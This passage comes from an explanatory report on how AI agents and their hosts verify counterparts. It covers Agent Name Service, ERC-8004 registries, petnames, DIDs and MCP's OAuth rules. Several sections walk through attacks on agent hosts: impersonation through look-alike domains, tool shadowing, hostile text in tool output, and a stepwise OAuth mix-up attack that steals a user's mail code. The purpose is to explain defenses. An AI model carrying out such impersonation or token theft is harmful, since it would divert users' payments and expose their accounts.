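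DigiNotar got no such transition because nobody could tell which of its certificates were genuine. Even so, the Dutch tax administration accepted the remaining risk and kept using some of its certificates after the mass revocations that autumn. Removing a CA also hurts the honest organizations that depend on it.

### Certificates for agents

*Agent Name Service (ANS)* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025) proposed a similar system for agents. A registration authority would check an applicant's identity, get a certificate from a CA and enter the agent in a registry. One of the paper's example names is `a2a://textProcessor.DocumentTranslation.AcmeCorp.v2.1.hipaa`, which includes the protocol, the agent's capability and its provider. The paper suggests that an authority similar to ICANN could decide who may use the name `AcmeCorp`.

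A later design avoids that decision by using domain names, which already have owners. Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, shorten the name to a version and a domain. The hotel company's booking agent might be `ans://v1.0.0.booking.hotel.example`. The registration authority tests control of the domain with ACME, as a web CA does, and the agent ends up with two certificates:

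| Certificate | Who signs it | What it links to a key |
|---|---|---|
| Server certificate | A public CA | The domain `booking.hotel.example` |
| Identity certificate | A private CA that works with the registration authority | Version 1.0.0 of the agent at that domain |

The server certificate is the ordinary kind that websites use. The hotel company would present the identity certificate when its agent contacts another registered agent, so that the other agent can check who is contacting it.

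The operator has to register again whenever the agent's software changes, which creates a record of which version the operator declared and when. The record doesn't prove that the server is running that version, so an operator who changed the software without registering again would keep a valid certificate. Courtney and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

The draft also doesn't fully solve its own opening example, in which a company's payment agent is about to send $50,000 to a supplier, but an impostor has set up a look-alike domain with a valid certificate. Because the impostor controls that domain, it could also pass the basic ANS test. Operators can optionally add a Legal Entity Identifier, a standard code for a registered organization, but this would help only if the payment agent knew the supplier's code and somebody had checked that the registrant was entitled to use it.

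#### What the log records

ANS has its own transparency log, with the same kind of Merkle tree. The registration authority adds an entry when an agent's registration becomes active or is renewed, revoked or retired. Each entry includes the agent's name and version, hashes of both certificates, the method used to check the domain and the part of the registration authority that checked it. The log can also hold a hash of the agent's description if the operator submitted one.

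The log doesn't record what the agent does. A hash in the log can show that the hotel company's description hasn't changed since registration, but the company wrote that description itself. GoDaddy's *Discover Verified AI Agents*, which presents the best-known deployment, promises "No more uncertainty about who operates an agent or what it actually does," but the second half of that promise overstates what the log can show.

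Clients can choose how much to check, and the draft names three levels:

| Level | What the client checks |
|---|---|
| Bronze | The server certificate, as on any secure website |
| Silver | Also a hash of that certificate in the domain's DNS records, protected by DNSSEC |
| Gold | Also the entry in the transparency log |

Most domains couldn't support Silver today because they lack DNSSEC signatures. If the DNSSEC check isn't possible, the client falls back to the ordinary certificate check. It can also fall back when the log is unreachable, but it has to record the downgrade. A browser that requires Certificate Transparency is stricter and refuses a certificate without the signed promises. ANS has a similar but optional feature that lets operators attach a receipt from the log to the agent's description, so clients can check it without contacting the log.

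#### Who watches the log

The draft describes a program called an Agent Integrity Monitor, which fetches the agent's current DNS records and description and compares them with the log. If someone changed the hotel's DNS record to point to a different Agent Card, the monitor should detect the difference within 24 hours and publish a finding.

A monitor can't revoke anything, and the registration authority must confirm a reported problem itself before acting. It can then publish a notice telling directories to stop listing the agent, and withdraw the notice if the problem goes away. These precautions stop a dishonest monitor from getting a competitor delisted, but they also give an impostor more time to operate.

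This comparison finds agents that no longer match their registration, but not agents that should never have been registered, because a false registration can match its log entry. To catch those, the hotel company would have to watch the log for unexpected entries under its own domain. Other companies can build alert services on the public log, but Cloudflare's experience suggests that owners will miss entries unless the alerts are specific and few.

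Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that one organization may run both the registration authority and the log. Anyone who compromised that organization could forge registrations without any independent check. In GoDaddy's deployment, the company's own CA signs the server certificates unless the operator supplies one, and GoDaddy also hosts the log. DigiNotar's investigators had a similar problem because the intruder controlled the evidence about its certificates.

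The draft's main proposed safeguard is to publish the log's root on an outside ledger, which would make it difficult to rewrite old entries unnoticed. This wouldn't help with a false registration that entered the log at the proper time, since the ledger would preserve that entry like any other.

#### How widely is it used?

ANS is at an early stage. GoDaddy's *Building trust at internet scale* presents the company's registry as a proof of concept. Agents that register there earn an "ANS-verified" badge, according to TechRadar's *Feeling swamped by all the different AI agent names?*. In June 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced plans to take on the standard, and ANS formally became one of its projects on 10 November, with support from 11 organizations. The specification now consists of seven documents, which Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes as drafts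 under active development.

The Linux Foundation's examples of early use are other discovery tools. The AGNTCY project's directory service can verify ANS identities, and the ANS Finder tool works with another specification for finding agents. These examples show that developers can connect ANS to other systems, but they provide little evidence of how many agents have registered, and GoDaddy's page on the registry gives no number. For security, it matters more how many hosts reject an agent that fails the check, and there is no good evidence that many do.

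ANS also has rivals. Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben* (2026) counts about half a dozen proposals for listing agents in DNS, including ones from Verisign and the registry company Identity Digital. The IETF held a special session on the subject in July but had not formed a working group by September. Some of the proposals solve different parts of the problem and could work together.

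### Who would remove a bad issuer?

If a registration authority for agents failed as badly as DigiNotar did, browser makers could only partly help. ANS server certificates come from public CAs, so if Microsoft or Apple removed one of those CAs from its root store, it would also protect hosts that rely on that store.

Identity certificates are outside this system. The CA/Browser Forum's rules don't let a public CA put an ANS name in a website certificate, so ANS uses a private CA, which isn't subject to the Forum's limits on certificate lifetimes. For now, ANS's software kit installs the private CA's root key on each client. Courtney and colleagues expect that with several registration authorities, the kit would instead fetch a list of approved ones from a shared registry. Whoever maintained that list would have much of the power that browser makers have today.

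For the longer term, the draft suggests a standards body like the CA/Browser Forum. This would help with common rules, but the Forum doesn't remove CAs. Each browser maker decides which CAs to remove and enforces its decision through software updates. A similar body for agents would also depend on others to act on its findings.

Host makers are the best candidates to maintain lists of trusted issuers. They already control the software that connects to other agents, and a few large companies could protect many users with one update. They also have the most direct reason to act, because the victims would be their customers. But anyone can build a host, and a small developer who copies the default list may never update it. Large host makers could reduce this problem by publishing their lists for others to use, much as Mozilla's root store serves many programs besides Firefox.

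Directories could remove agents certified by a bad authority from their listings, but this wouldn't affect an orchestrator that had already saved the hotel agent's address. The Linux Foundation's steering committee is more neutral than any one company, but it governs the specification and can't make a host reject a certificate.

Commercial interests complicate the choice. CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* (2026) points out that companies in the domain business are positioning themselves to shape this infrastructure, and GoDaddy would earn money from the domains and certificates that agents need. A commercial interest doesn't disqualify a company. Google makes a browser and runs a CA, and Chrome's special treatment of Google's own sites exposed the DigiNotar attack. Because of these interests, though, the organization that decides whom to distrust shouldn't also be the only issuer.

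Having several issuers also makes it easier to remove an untrustworthy one. Browser makers could drop DigiNotar and phase out Entrust because websites could get certificates elsewhere. If nearly all registered agents depended on one registration authority, a host maker would probably hesitate to remove it, because doing so would cut off honest operators along with the impostors.

Somebody also has to notice the failure. In 2011, a person saw a browser warning and asked about it in public. When Nora's host rejects a certificate during a booking, it may report only that the hotel is unavailable, or its model may try another hotel. Host makers would need to record these rejections and send them to someone who investigates. Otherwise, an attack like the one on DigiNotar's victims could look like a series of unrelated connection errors.

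## Can names be readable, secure and free of a central authority?

Domain names and certificates both depend on organizations that can make mistakes or lose control of their systems. An obvious alternative is for Nora's host to look up a name like `mail` and get the right key without trusting a registry or a certificate authority.

In October 2001, the programmer Zooko Wilcox-O'Hearn argued that this probably can't be done. His essay, *Names* (2001), claims that a naming system can have at most two of three properties, a claim now known as Zooko's triangle:

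- **Human-readable:** people can remember the names and use them.
- **Secure:** an attacker can't make a lookup return a wrong value, where a rule of ownership that applies to everyone determines what counts as wrong.
- **Distributed:** no central authority controls the names, so people who don't trust one another can share them.

The argument depends on what Nora's host can check by itself. Suppose a stranger tells it that a key belongs to a particular name. If the name is a hash of the key, the host can compute the hash and compare. If the name is `mail`, the host can't check the stranger's statement from the name alone, so it has to ask somebody. Unless everyone asks the same party, two people can get different answers. Wilcox-O'Hearn acknowledged that he hadn't proved his claim and invited readers to show him a design with all three properties.

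### Three ways to name a mail server

The email company could use a hash of its public key as its server's name, perhaps `b7e19c…`. This name is secure and needs no authority, but Nora couldn't remember it and probably wouldn't notice if someone gave her a different one.

A domain name such as `mail.example.com` is readable. Wilcox-O'Hearn counts DNS as secure but centralized, and two critics dispute the "secure" part for different reasons. Finch (2012) points out that a central authority can cancel or reassign a name. He considers this an attack on the name, so in his view a centralized system can't be fully secure. Marc Stiegler of HP Labs wrote that phishing shows domain names to be insecure, in a paper summarized by iang (2005) in *Marc Stiegler*.

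Finch's objection depends on who decides ownership of a name. If the registry does, a name it reassigns still returns the "right" value. Stiegler's objection is about what people see. The look-alike `examp1e.com` leads where its owner wants, so the lookup works correctly even though the name deceives Nora. A system can therefore be secure in Wilcox-O'Hearn's sense and do nothing to stop squatting.

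The third option is a personal contact list. Nora's phone shows "Mom" when her mother calls. The name is readable, no authority had to approve it, and a stranger can't take it over by choosing the same name. A contact list avoids the triangle because its names don't have to mean the same thing to everyone, so "Mom" can refer to different people on different phones.

### A public list without an owner

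The programmer Aaron Swartz published the best-known attempt to get all three properties in one shared system on 6 January 2011. Light (2017), in *A Brief History of Blockchain Name Systems*, credits the proposal with anticipating later blockchain names. Swartz proposed a public list that many computers would copy. Each line would link a name to a key, and the first line to use a name would be the valid one.

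To add a line, a computer would have to find a number that made the hash of the whole list begin with *N* zero bits. This takes about 2^*N* attempts on average, or roughly a million for *N* = 20 and a trillion for *N* = 40. To steal an old name, an attacker would have to redo this work for the old line and every line after it, then persuade other computers to accept the new list.

Namecoin, which started that April, credits Swartz's proposal and another called BitDNS with the concept behind it. It is a digital currency derived from Bitcoin, and its blockchain, a shared record that grows one block at a time, also stores names. Most of these are web addresses ending in `.bit`. Kalodner, Carlsten and colleagues (2015), in *An empirical study of Namecoin and lessons for decentralized namespace design*, explain how someone registers one:

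1. **The buyer publishes a hash of the name.** This reserves the name without revealing it, so nobody watching can register it first.
2. **The buyer waits for 12 more blocks.** At about ten minutes a block, this takes two hours.
3. **The buyer reveals the name and gives it a value.** The value is usually a server's address.
4. **The owner signs any later change.** The same kind of transaction can renew the name, change its value or transfer it to someone else.

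The Ethereum Name Service (ENS) does something similar with names ending in `.eth` on Ethereum, a blockchain that can also run programs. Luo, Xu and Tyson say ENS is appealing because it gives owners more control than ordinary domains do, which registrars and authorities can take down. They found that ENS grew during its first four years.

Both systems meet Wilcox-O'Hearn's definitions reasonably well. The names are readable, and Kalodner and colleagues say everyone will see the same Namecoin records as long as the participants who control most of its computing power follow the rules. That majority could itself be seen as an authority, but no single company runs it.

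### First come, first served

These systems work without an authority because whoever registers a name first owns it, but that rule also invites squatting. Anyone can register a famous name before its rightful owner does, and the blockchain then correctly lists that person as the owner. The developer of `postmark-mcp` took an unclaimed name on npm in much the same way, but npm's operators could have removed his package, while Namecoin has no operator with that power.

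Kalodner and colleagues measured how far squatting had gone. Namecoin had 196,023 active names, 119,624 of them `.bit` domains. Squatters often put the same contact details in every name they hope to sell, so the researchers looked for values that appeared many times. They estimated that squatters held at least 76 percent of the `.bit` domains. Then they looked for domains that led to a real website:

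| `.bit` domains remaining after each step | Number |
|---|---|
| All registered domains | 119,624 |
| Have settings that could lead to a server | 9,354 |
| Return a response when visited | 5,374 |
| Don't belong to three large squatters | 745 |
| Aren't duplicates | 455 |
| Aren't error pages or default pages | 278 |
| Have more than a few words or images | 222 |
| Aren't also available at an ordinary domain | 28 |

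The final figure, about one domain in 4,300, may be slightly low because the researchers checked only each domain's front page over an unencrypted connection. But even the 222 sites with real content are a tiny share of the total, and 194 of them also had an ordinary address.

It is harder to say how much squatting contributed to this failure. Visitors needed special software or settings to open a `.bit` address, and registering one required downloading about 1.6 gigabytes of data and buying Namecoin's currency. These obstacles might have kept most people away even without squatters.

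The researchers estimated that no more than about 250 names had ever passed from squatters to ordinary users. By contrast, OneName, a service for personal profiles on the same blockchain, had roughly 20,000 distinct, well-formed entries. People usually reached these profiles through links or searches, so having the perfect name mattered less. The comparison suggests that the blockchain could store names well enough and that the problem was distributing scarce, valuable ones.

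Higher prices might have reduced squatting. Namecoin's registration fee started at 50 coins but halved about every two months until it disappeared, leaving only small charges. Kalodner and colleagues call the fees far too low to deter squatters, but they warn that an auction could give `bankofamerica.com` to a criminal who expects to earn more from it than the bank would pay. A blockchain can't apply trademark law to such a dispute as an ordinary registrar can, because it applies only rules that someone has turned into code.

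*Namecoin, squatting and decentralized solutions to Zooko's triangle*, a post on a mailing list about secure messaging, raises the question of whether a secure system full of squatters would count as a solution. It would by the 2001 definitions. But if Nora trusts a readable name that belongs to a stranger, she is worse off than with an unreadable one.

### Losing a key

If the email company forgets its password at a domain registrar, it can prove its identity another way and recover its account. With a blockchain name, the private key is usually the only proof of ownership, so losing it has different consequences under different rules:

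| Rule | If the owner loses the key | Who can take the name away |
|---|---|---|
| The owner keeps the name forever | Nobody can ever update it | Only someone who gets the key |
| The name expires unless the owner renews it | It becomes available to everyone | Anyone, after it expires |
| Other people can force a sale | Someone can buy it and put it back into use | Anyone willing to pay |
| A registrar manages the name | The registrar can restore access | The registrar, the registry, a court or someone who deceives them |

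Namecoin uses the second rule, with a period of 36,000 blocks, or about 250 days. If the email company lost the key to a `.bit` name, its server could keep working for months. Then a stranger could register the name, and every host that relied on it would start sending mail to the stranger's server. Theft of the key is worse, because the thief can transfer the name immediately with a signature that is indistinguishable from the owner's.

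Restoring a name to its rightful owner requires someone who can decide who that is and override the current key. Anyone with that power can also take the name from its rightful owner, by mistake or under pressure, because recovery and seizure are technically the same operation. An owner can avoid some of the risk by arranging, before losing a key, for any two of three keys to control the name.

Kalodner and colleagues find a similar conflict between preventing squatting and preventing seizure. Rules that make it harder to keep an unused name also make it easier for a rich opponent to take a name in use.

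### Labels that belong to the user

Wilcox-O'Hearn suggested another solution in his original essay. People could share secure, unreadable names, and each person's computer could translate them into readable ones, as a contact list does. These local names are called petnames.

*Pet Names*, a page of notes that appears to reproduce Stiegler's definitions, separates three things that people tend to confuse. A key identifies one party securely. A nickname is what that party calls itself, and anyone else can use the same one. A petname is what the user calls that party, and it refers to exactly one key. Each key has only one petname, so there is never a choice of petnames to display.

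Nora's host could treat her servers the same way:

| Nora's label | What the host binds it to | What the server calls itself |
|---|---|---|
| `mail` | The email company's public key | Example Mail |
| `weather` | One version of the weather developer's package, with its hash | Mail |

The weather developer has named his server "Mail", but this doesn't change the first column. When the model calls `mail_send_email`, the host looks up `mail` in this table, connects to the email company's server and checks that the server holds the matching private key before sending the call. The name is readable to Nora and her model, an outsider can't redirect it by choosing the same name, and no organization had to decide who owns the word "mail".

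This works only if the host keeps the table outside the model's context and doesn't fill in the labels from `serverInfo` or a developer's sample configuration. The host can suggest a label, but Nora should confirm it. The host should also refuse to use the same label for two servers.

The host also has to show Nora which names she chose. In a comment on iang's post, Stiegler explains that a petname doesn't have to be secret. An attacker may guess that Nora calls her email server `mail`, but she is protected because petnames look different on screen from names that other people supplied. A model reading plain text can't see that difference, which is another reason for the host, not the model, to match labels with keys.

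#### A key or an address?

The host could bind `mail` to the company's verified web address instead of its key. The choice matters when something goes wrong:

| Event | Label bound to a key | Label bound to an address |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker hijacks the domain and gets a false certificate | The host refuses to connect | The host connects to the attacker |
| The company replaces its key | The host stops until it can confirm the new key | The host continues as usual |
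| The company loses its key | Nora has to set up the server again | The company gets a new certificate |
| The company gives up its domain | The host can still recognize the old key at a new address | The next owner can receive Nora's mail |

Binding to an address is easier, and hosts could do it now with the certificates servers already have. But the address still depends on central authorities, namely DNS and certificate authorities. A binding to a key depends on them only when the host first gets the key, and not at all if Nora gets the key some other way. The company could make key changes less disruptive by signing each new key with the old one.

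Neither version protects Nora from tool shadowing, since the host would still deliver a call with the wrong recipient to the right server.

There is also little evidence about how well people use petnames. Stiegler's paper mentions informal experiments in which people found them intuitive. The best-known browser version, a Firefox extension, no longer exists. Contact lists are better evidence that people can manage local names, but people mostly add contacts they already know.

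### Meeting a stranger

Nora's host has never dealt with a hotel in Keswick, so it has no petname to help it choose one. The hotel's Agent Card supplies a name, but an impostor's card can supply the same name. If Nora gives the impostor a petname, the host will reliably take her back to the impostor when she uses it.

In *Petnames*, Lemmer-Webber, Miller and colleagues propose letting people borrow names, called edge names, from parties they already know. In their example, Ben gets a call from a woman he hasn't saved in his contacts. His phone displays "Alyssa ⇒ Jane Nym" because his friend Alyssa has shared that name for the number. Another character scans a code on a pizzeria's advertisement. The code contains only a phone number, so her phone adds the pizzeria's name from a business directory that verifies local businesses' identities.

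For Nora, the equivalent might be "Keswick tourist office ⇒ Lakeside Hotel", if she already had a label for the tourist office and it published a list of hotels' keys. DNS could be another source, displayed as "dns ⇒ hotel.example". She would still rely on other people's judgment, and a careless tourist office could send her to an impostor. But she could choose whom to rely on, and a mistake by one source wouldn't affect people who used another.

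If nobody Nora knows has named the hotel, her host has only the name that the hotel proposes in its card. Lemmer-Webber and colleagues would display such a name differently and add a number if it resembled a name she already had, as in "Pizza Piano.2". She could then tell that the two parties are different, but not which one is genuine.

Local names also can't be passed from one agent to another reliably. If Nora's host asked the hotel's agent to send a receipt to `mail`, the hotel's agent might have its own entry called `mail`. So the host has to replace the label with the full address or key before passing on the request. Wilcox-O'Hearn noted the same limit for people, who couldn't say these names to one another or print them on billboards.

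### Decentralized identifiers

Agents with no prior contact need identifiers they can exchange. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, has a format for these called the decentralized identifier (DID). A DID starts with `did:`, followed by the name of a method and a string that the method defines. The method determines how a program finds the matching public key and who can change it, so DIDs that use different methods can have very different properties.

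A `did:key` identifier is an encoded public key. Nora's host can extract the key without asking anyone, and no organization can reassign the identifier. However, the owner can't replace the key without changing the identifier. If someone steals the key, the owner has to create a new identifier and tell everyone, while the thief can keep using the old one.

A `did:web` identifier contains a domain name. For `did:web:booking.hotel.example`, the host uses an encrypted connection to fetch a file from that domain listing the hotel's current keys. The hotel can replace a lost key by changing the file, but anyone who takes over the domain can change it too. The identifier therefore depends on the same registries and certificate authorities as an ordinary website, although it is called decentralized. The MCP Registry's domain namespaces and the Agent Name Service also depend on them.

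| Identifier | Readable? | What its security depends on | Central authority? | Who can take it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `did:key` | No | The owner's private key | None | Nobody, though a thief can share it |
| `did:web` | Yes | DNS and web certificates | Yes | The registrar, the registry or a hijacker |
| ERC-8004 agent number | No | The blockchain and the owner's private key | None in the basic design | Someone who gets the owner's key |
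| Label on Nora's host | Yes | The key or address behind it | None for the label | Nora, or software that can change her settings |

Some agent protocols already use DIDs. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) lists the Agent Network Protocol as one of them. It passes messages across networks of agents without a central registry. CORAL combines DIDs with blockchain wallets that hold its agents' keys. Louck and colleagues consider CORAL's dependence on an outside blockchain a weakness.

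Lemmer-Webber and colleagues open their paper with "If we ever show a DID to a user we have failed." They are clearly right about `did:key` identifiers. Nora's host should store the identifier and show her a label.

### The ERC-8004 registry

ERC-8004 is a proposed Ethereum standard that records agents on a blockchain. In the official discussion thread, *ERC-8004*, its proposers describe it as an extension of A2A that lets agents from different organizations find and choose one another without an existing relationship. It defines three registries, for identity, reputation and validation. The contracts went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, but the standard was still listed as a draft in June, according to *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*.

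*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the identity registry, where anyone can register an agent and receive the next available number. The number belongs to a token that the owner can transfer, like a digital collectible. The token links to a file that describes the agent and lists its services' addresses. The owner can host this file on a website or write its contents into the link itself. An agent's full identifier consists of the blockchain, the registry and the number.

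This identifier is unique and needs no approval, but Nora can't learn anything about a hotel from "agent 4,217 on Ethereum". The readable name is in the file, where the registry can't check whether someone else uses it. An impostor can therefore use the same name as the hotel, whereas on Namecoin the impostor would have to register it first. In the petname system's terms, the number is a key and the name in the file is only a nickname.

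A further risk is that the token can be transferred, so a host that remembered only the agent's number might not notice that the hotel had sold the token. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) reports 1,961 transfers involving 1,816 of the first 10,000 agents. Many transfers may be harmless. Xiong and colleagues describe platforms that register agents in bulk and then pass them to users, including an account associated with the platform Nookplot that passed on 6,909 of its 6,975 tokens.

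The registry also doesn't establish that entries on different blockchains belong to the same agent. An owner can list other registrations in the agent's file, but Xiong and colleagues note that nobody verifies these links. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes that owners prove them with signatures. Without a check like this, an impostor could list the real hotel's Ethereum number in a file on another blockchain.

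#### How many agents are there?

Registration numbers have grown quickly, but most entries don't describe a working agent. Xiong and colleagues counted 173,473 registrations on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026:

| Blockchain | Registrations | No link to a file | Valid file that lists a service |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNB Smart Chain | 90,145 | 9% | 4% |
| Base | 50,985 | 37% | 15% |
| Ethereum | 32,343 | 53% | 3% |

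The last column works out to about 12,000 agents, or 7 percent of the total. Even these agents had only listed a service, which doesn't prove that the service worked as described.

Liu studied the first 10,000 Ethereum registrations and found that all of them appeared within 7.7 hours. They belonged to 394 wallets, ten of which held just over half. One person can have many wallets, so fewer than 394 people may have been involved. Only 72 of the registrations had a description that Liu could retrieve and read.

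By October 2026, the analytics site ASPERN had counted 941,317 registrations with 703,467 distinct owners. It could read a description for 203,619 of the registrations, or 22 percent. The increase since May is only approximate, because ASPERN may cover more blockchains than Xiong and colleagues did. Its 22 percent also can't be compared directly with their 7 percent, because a readable description doesn't have to list a service. ASPERN also tried to contact 2,579 agent hosts, and 683 answered.

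One participant in the *ERC-8004* thread objects that the standard is basically a registry of service addresses and that its title, "Trustless Agents", overstates what it does. The criticism is fair when it comes to identity, because an entry shows which key controls a number and where that key's holder says the agent is, but not which company the holder represents. Another contributor suggested adding DIDs to each entry. A `did:web` could connect the number to the hotel's domain if the hotel confirmed the link from its own website, but the entry would then depend on DNS again.

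Taking a number away from its owner normally requires the owner's private key. This assumes nobody can replace the registry's code, so a host maker should check who, if anyone, has that power on each blockchain. Nora's host could then bind her label for the hotel to both the agent's number and the number's current owner, and ask her again if that owner changed.

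## What should an agent verify before it trusts a counterpart?

A pinned hash, a web certificate and an entry in a blockchain registry prove different things about a counterpart. A host that treats any one of them as a general sign of trustworthiness will eventually trust the wrong party. Its developer has to decide which guarantee the host needs before choosing a check.

### Six separate guarantees

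| Guarantee | Evidence for it | Impersonation it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same party as before | A stored key, perhaps behind a petname | A stranger who takes over a familiar label | A party that was dishonest from the start |
| Control of a claimed name | A certificate for the domain, or a signature that traces back to it | A copy of the hotel's card on another domain | A look-alike name that its owner really does control |
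| Unchanged software or definitions | A stored hash, or attestation for a program running elsewhere | A server that changes after approval | Harm that was already in the approved version |
| Authority from a named person | A credential from that person for this kind of action | An agent that falsely claims to act for Nora | A permitted action that Nora didn't want |
| A fresh message for this recipient | A named recipient, an expiry time and a one-time number, all under a signature | An old approval that someone sends again, or sends elsewhere | A new message from a sender that an attacker controls |
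| Someone answerable for harm | A verified legal identity, a contract and records | None directly, though it discourages impostors who can be traced | An operator who disappears or can't pay |

These guarantees are largely independent. Nora's host can recognize the weather developer's key every day for a year without learning his name. It can also confirm that a domain belongs to the hotel company without having dealt with the company before. A message can carry Nora's genuine approval and still be a copy of one she sent last month.

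None of the six stops tool shadowing or helps when a model picks the wrong one of two correctly labeled tools. In both cases, the host reaches the server that the model named.

### A forecast and a deposit

A host should verify more when a mistake would do more harm. For example, Nora might ask her host for Saturday's forecast in Keswick, then ask it to pay a £180 deposit to a hotel there through a payment company's agent.

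| Guarantee | Forecast | Deposit |
|---|---|---|
| The same party as before | Useful, and cheap to check | Needed if Nora has paid this hotel before |
| Control of a claimed name | An ordinary web certificate is enough | The host should confirm the hotel's key or account through a second source |
| Unchanged definitions | A stored hash of `get_forecast` | A stored copy of the hotel's account details |
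| Authority from a named person | Not needed | Nora's approval of this payee and this amount |
| A fresh message | Hardly matters | An expiry time and a one-time number |
| Someone answerable | Not needed | A company that can refund her |

If the weather server gives Nora a false forecast, she might get wet on her walk. The server doesn't need to know who she is, and asking her to sign in would only create a record of where she plans to go. But the stakes are low only if the host keeps the forecast apart from her mail tools. A better certificate wouldn't stop hostile text in the forecast from affecting those tools.

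For the deposit, each missing guarantee allows a different loss. Without a check on the name, an impostor can receive the money. Without a record of Nora's authority, a compromised hotel agent can ask for £1,800 and say she agreed. Without a freshness check, someone can submit her real approval twice. And if nobody is answerable, she cannot recover the money even when the records show what happened.

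A rough calculation shows when the host should interrupt Nora. Suppose one counterpart in 1,000 is an impostor, a bad forecast costs her £2 and a stolen deposit costs her £180. The expected loss is then 0.2p per forecast and 18p per payment. If the chance is one in 50 for a new hotel from a directory, the expected loss per payment rises to £3.60. If Nora values the attention an interruption takes at about 20p, the host should ask her about the first payment to a new hotel but not about forecasts. These odds are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The host can run the automatic checks every time because they cost almost nothing per use.

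### What MCP's authorization rules supply

MCP provides some of these guarantees for remote servers through the OAuth standard. In the current version, as Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets it out, Nora's host connects to her mail server like this:

1. **The host asks without permission.** The mail server refuses and tells the host where to find its sign-in details.
2. **The host finds the authorization server.** This is the program that signs users in and issues access tokens. The email company may run it or use someone else's.
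3. **Nora signs in.** The host opens her browser at the authorization server, where she approves the access.
4. **The authorization server returns a code.** Her browser carries this code back to the host.
5. **The host exchanges the code for a token.** It then includes the token in every request to the mail server.

The result gives the mail server evidence that Nora approved this host, but it gives Nora no evidence that the server belongs to her email company, since an impostor can run a correct OAuth service for its own server.

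Authorization is optional in MCP, and servers on the user's own computer don't use this procedure. The rules for remote servers have developed quickly. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, trace the first four stages below:

| Revision | Main change |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No authentication requirement for remote servers |
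| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 becomes the framework for signing in to them |
| June 2025 | Servers publish which authorization server they use, and each token is for a named server |
| November 2025 | Client identity documents become the preferred way for hosts to identify themselves |
| July 2026 | Hosts check which authorization server answered them, and open registration is deprecated |

Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that the latest changes apply ideas OAuth users have known for years. This is mostly a strength, because engineers have had time to find the weaknesses in those ideas. But OAuth security advice is still changing. In a July draft, *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice*, Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues (2026) extend it to threats discovered after the earlier documents came out.

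### A token for one server

Most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. Suppose the email company lets an outside travel planner use its sign-in service. Nora approves the planner, and her host sends it a token. If the mail server also accepted that token, the planner could use it to read her mail.

Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, in *RFC 8707*, a 2020 internet standard, close this gap by having the client state where it intends to use the token. The authorization server can then restrict the token to that audience. MCP has required this of hosts since June 2025, with the stated aim of preventing "malicious servers from obtaining access tokens". It takes work by three parties:

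- **The host** names the server's exact address, both when it sends Nora to sign in and when it exchanges the code.
- **The authorization server** issues a token for that address only.
- **The MCP server** refuses any token that wasn't issued for it.

The protection is weaker if the authorization server ignores the address. In that case, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the MCP server to reject the token unless it can confirm another way that it is the intended recipient.

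A token can cover several servers, but it then grants every requested permission at each of them. If a host requests the "calendar" and "contacts" permissions at two servers, the token grants both permissions at both servers. Each server could also use the token at the other. Campbell and colleagues therefore encourage clients to name one server per request.

An MCP server often needs access to another service, such as a company's GitHub account. It must get a separate token from that service's authorization server and not forward the one it received from the host. Zhou and colleagues found this arrangement in 81 of the 119 servers they tested.

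Audience restriction doesn't help if Nora signs in to a look-alike server, because her host will get a token for the look-alike. It also doesn't help if a thief copies a token and uses it at the right server. Short expiry times limit how long the thief can use it.

### The mix-up attack and its defense

A host that deals with several authorization servers can lose track of which one has answered. In a mix-up attack, someone who controls one of them exploits this to get a code that another one issued. IETF's *RFC 9700*, a guide to OAuth security, describes the attack in general terms. In Nora's case, it would run as follows:

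1. Nora connects her host to the weather server. The host notes that she is signing in with the weather developer's authorization server and sends her browser there.
2. The weather developer's server immediately redirects her browser to the email company's authorization server.
3. Nora sees the email company's real sign-in page and approves. An attentive user might notice that this is the wrong company.
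4. The email company's authorization server sends a code back to the host through her browser.
5. The host still believes it is dealing with the weather developer, so it sends him the code to exchange for a token.
6. The weather developer now has a code for Nora's mail account.

Only the weather developer's computer is malicious in this sequence, and the email company's certificate is valid throughout. The mistake is possible because a standard OAuth response doesn't include the sender's identity. Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett explain in *RFC 9207* that a client that uses only one authorization server isn't vulnerable. Agent hosts are especially exposed because users connect them to many servers run by unrelated people.

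The defense adds the authorization server's identifier, called the issuer, to the server's response. Before opening the browser, Nora's host records the issuer of the server it means to use, `login.weather.example`. The email company's response includes its own issuer, `login.example.com`. The host compares the two, finds that they differ, and stops before step 5, so the weather developer never receives the code.

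The issuer in the response must match the expected issuer exactly, including capital letters and any trailing slash. If it doesn't match, the host must not show Nora any error message from that response. The host must also get the expected issuer from settings it has already validated, because a match with a false record doesn't verify the issuer.

The issuer in the response carries no signature and doesn't need one, because anyone who could alter the response on its way to the host could also read the code inside it without a mix-up attack. Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett cite a formal proof that the check works against this attack. The proof covers the protocol, not the software that implements it, so a host that skips the comparison gets no protection.

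MCP adopted the check in July 2026 but doesn't yet require authorization servers to send the issuer. This leaves four cases:

| The server's settings promise an issuer | The response contains one | What the host does |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Compares it with the record and stops if they differ |
| Yes | No | Rejects the response |
| No | Yes | Compares it with the record and stops if they differ |
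| No | No | Continues |

The last row shows the remaining gap. In an attack, the host treats the attacker's server as the one it is using, so it reads the attacker's settings. Nora's protection therefore depends on whether her email company's authorization server includes its issuer in its responses. If it does, her host will detect the mismatch regardless of the attacker's settings. According to the Model Context Protocol specification, a later version is expected to make the issuer mandatory.

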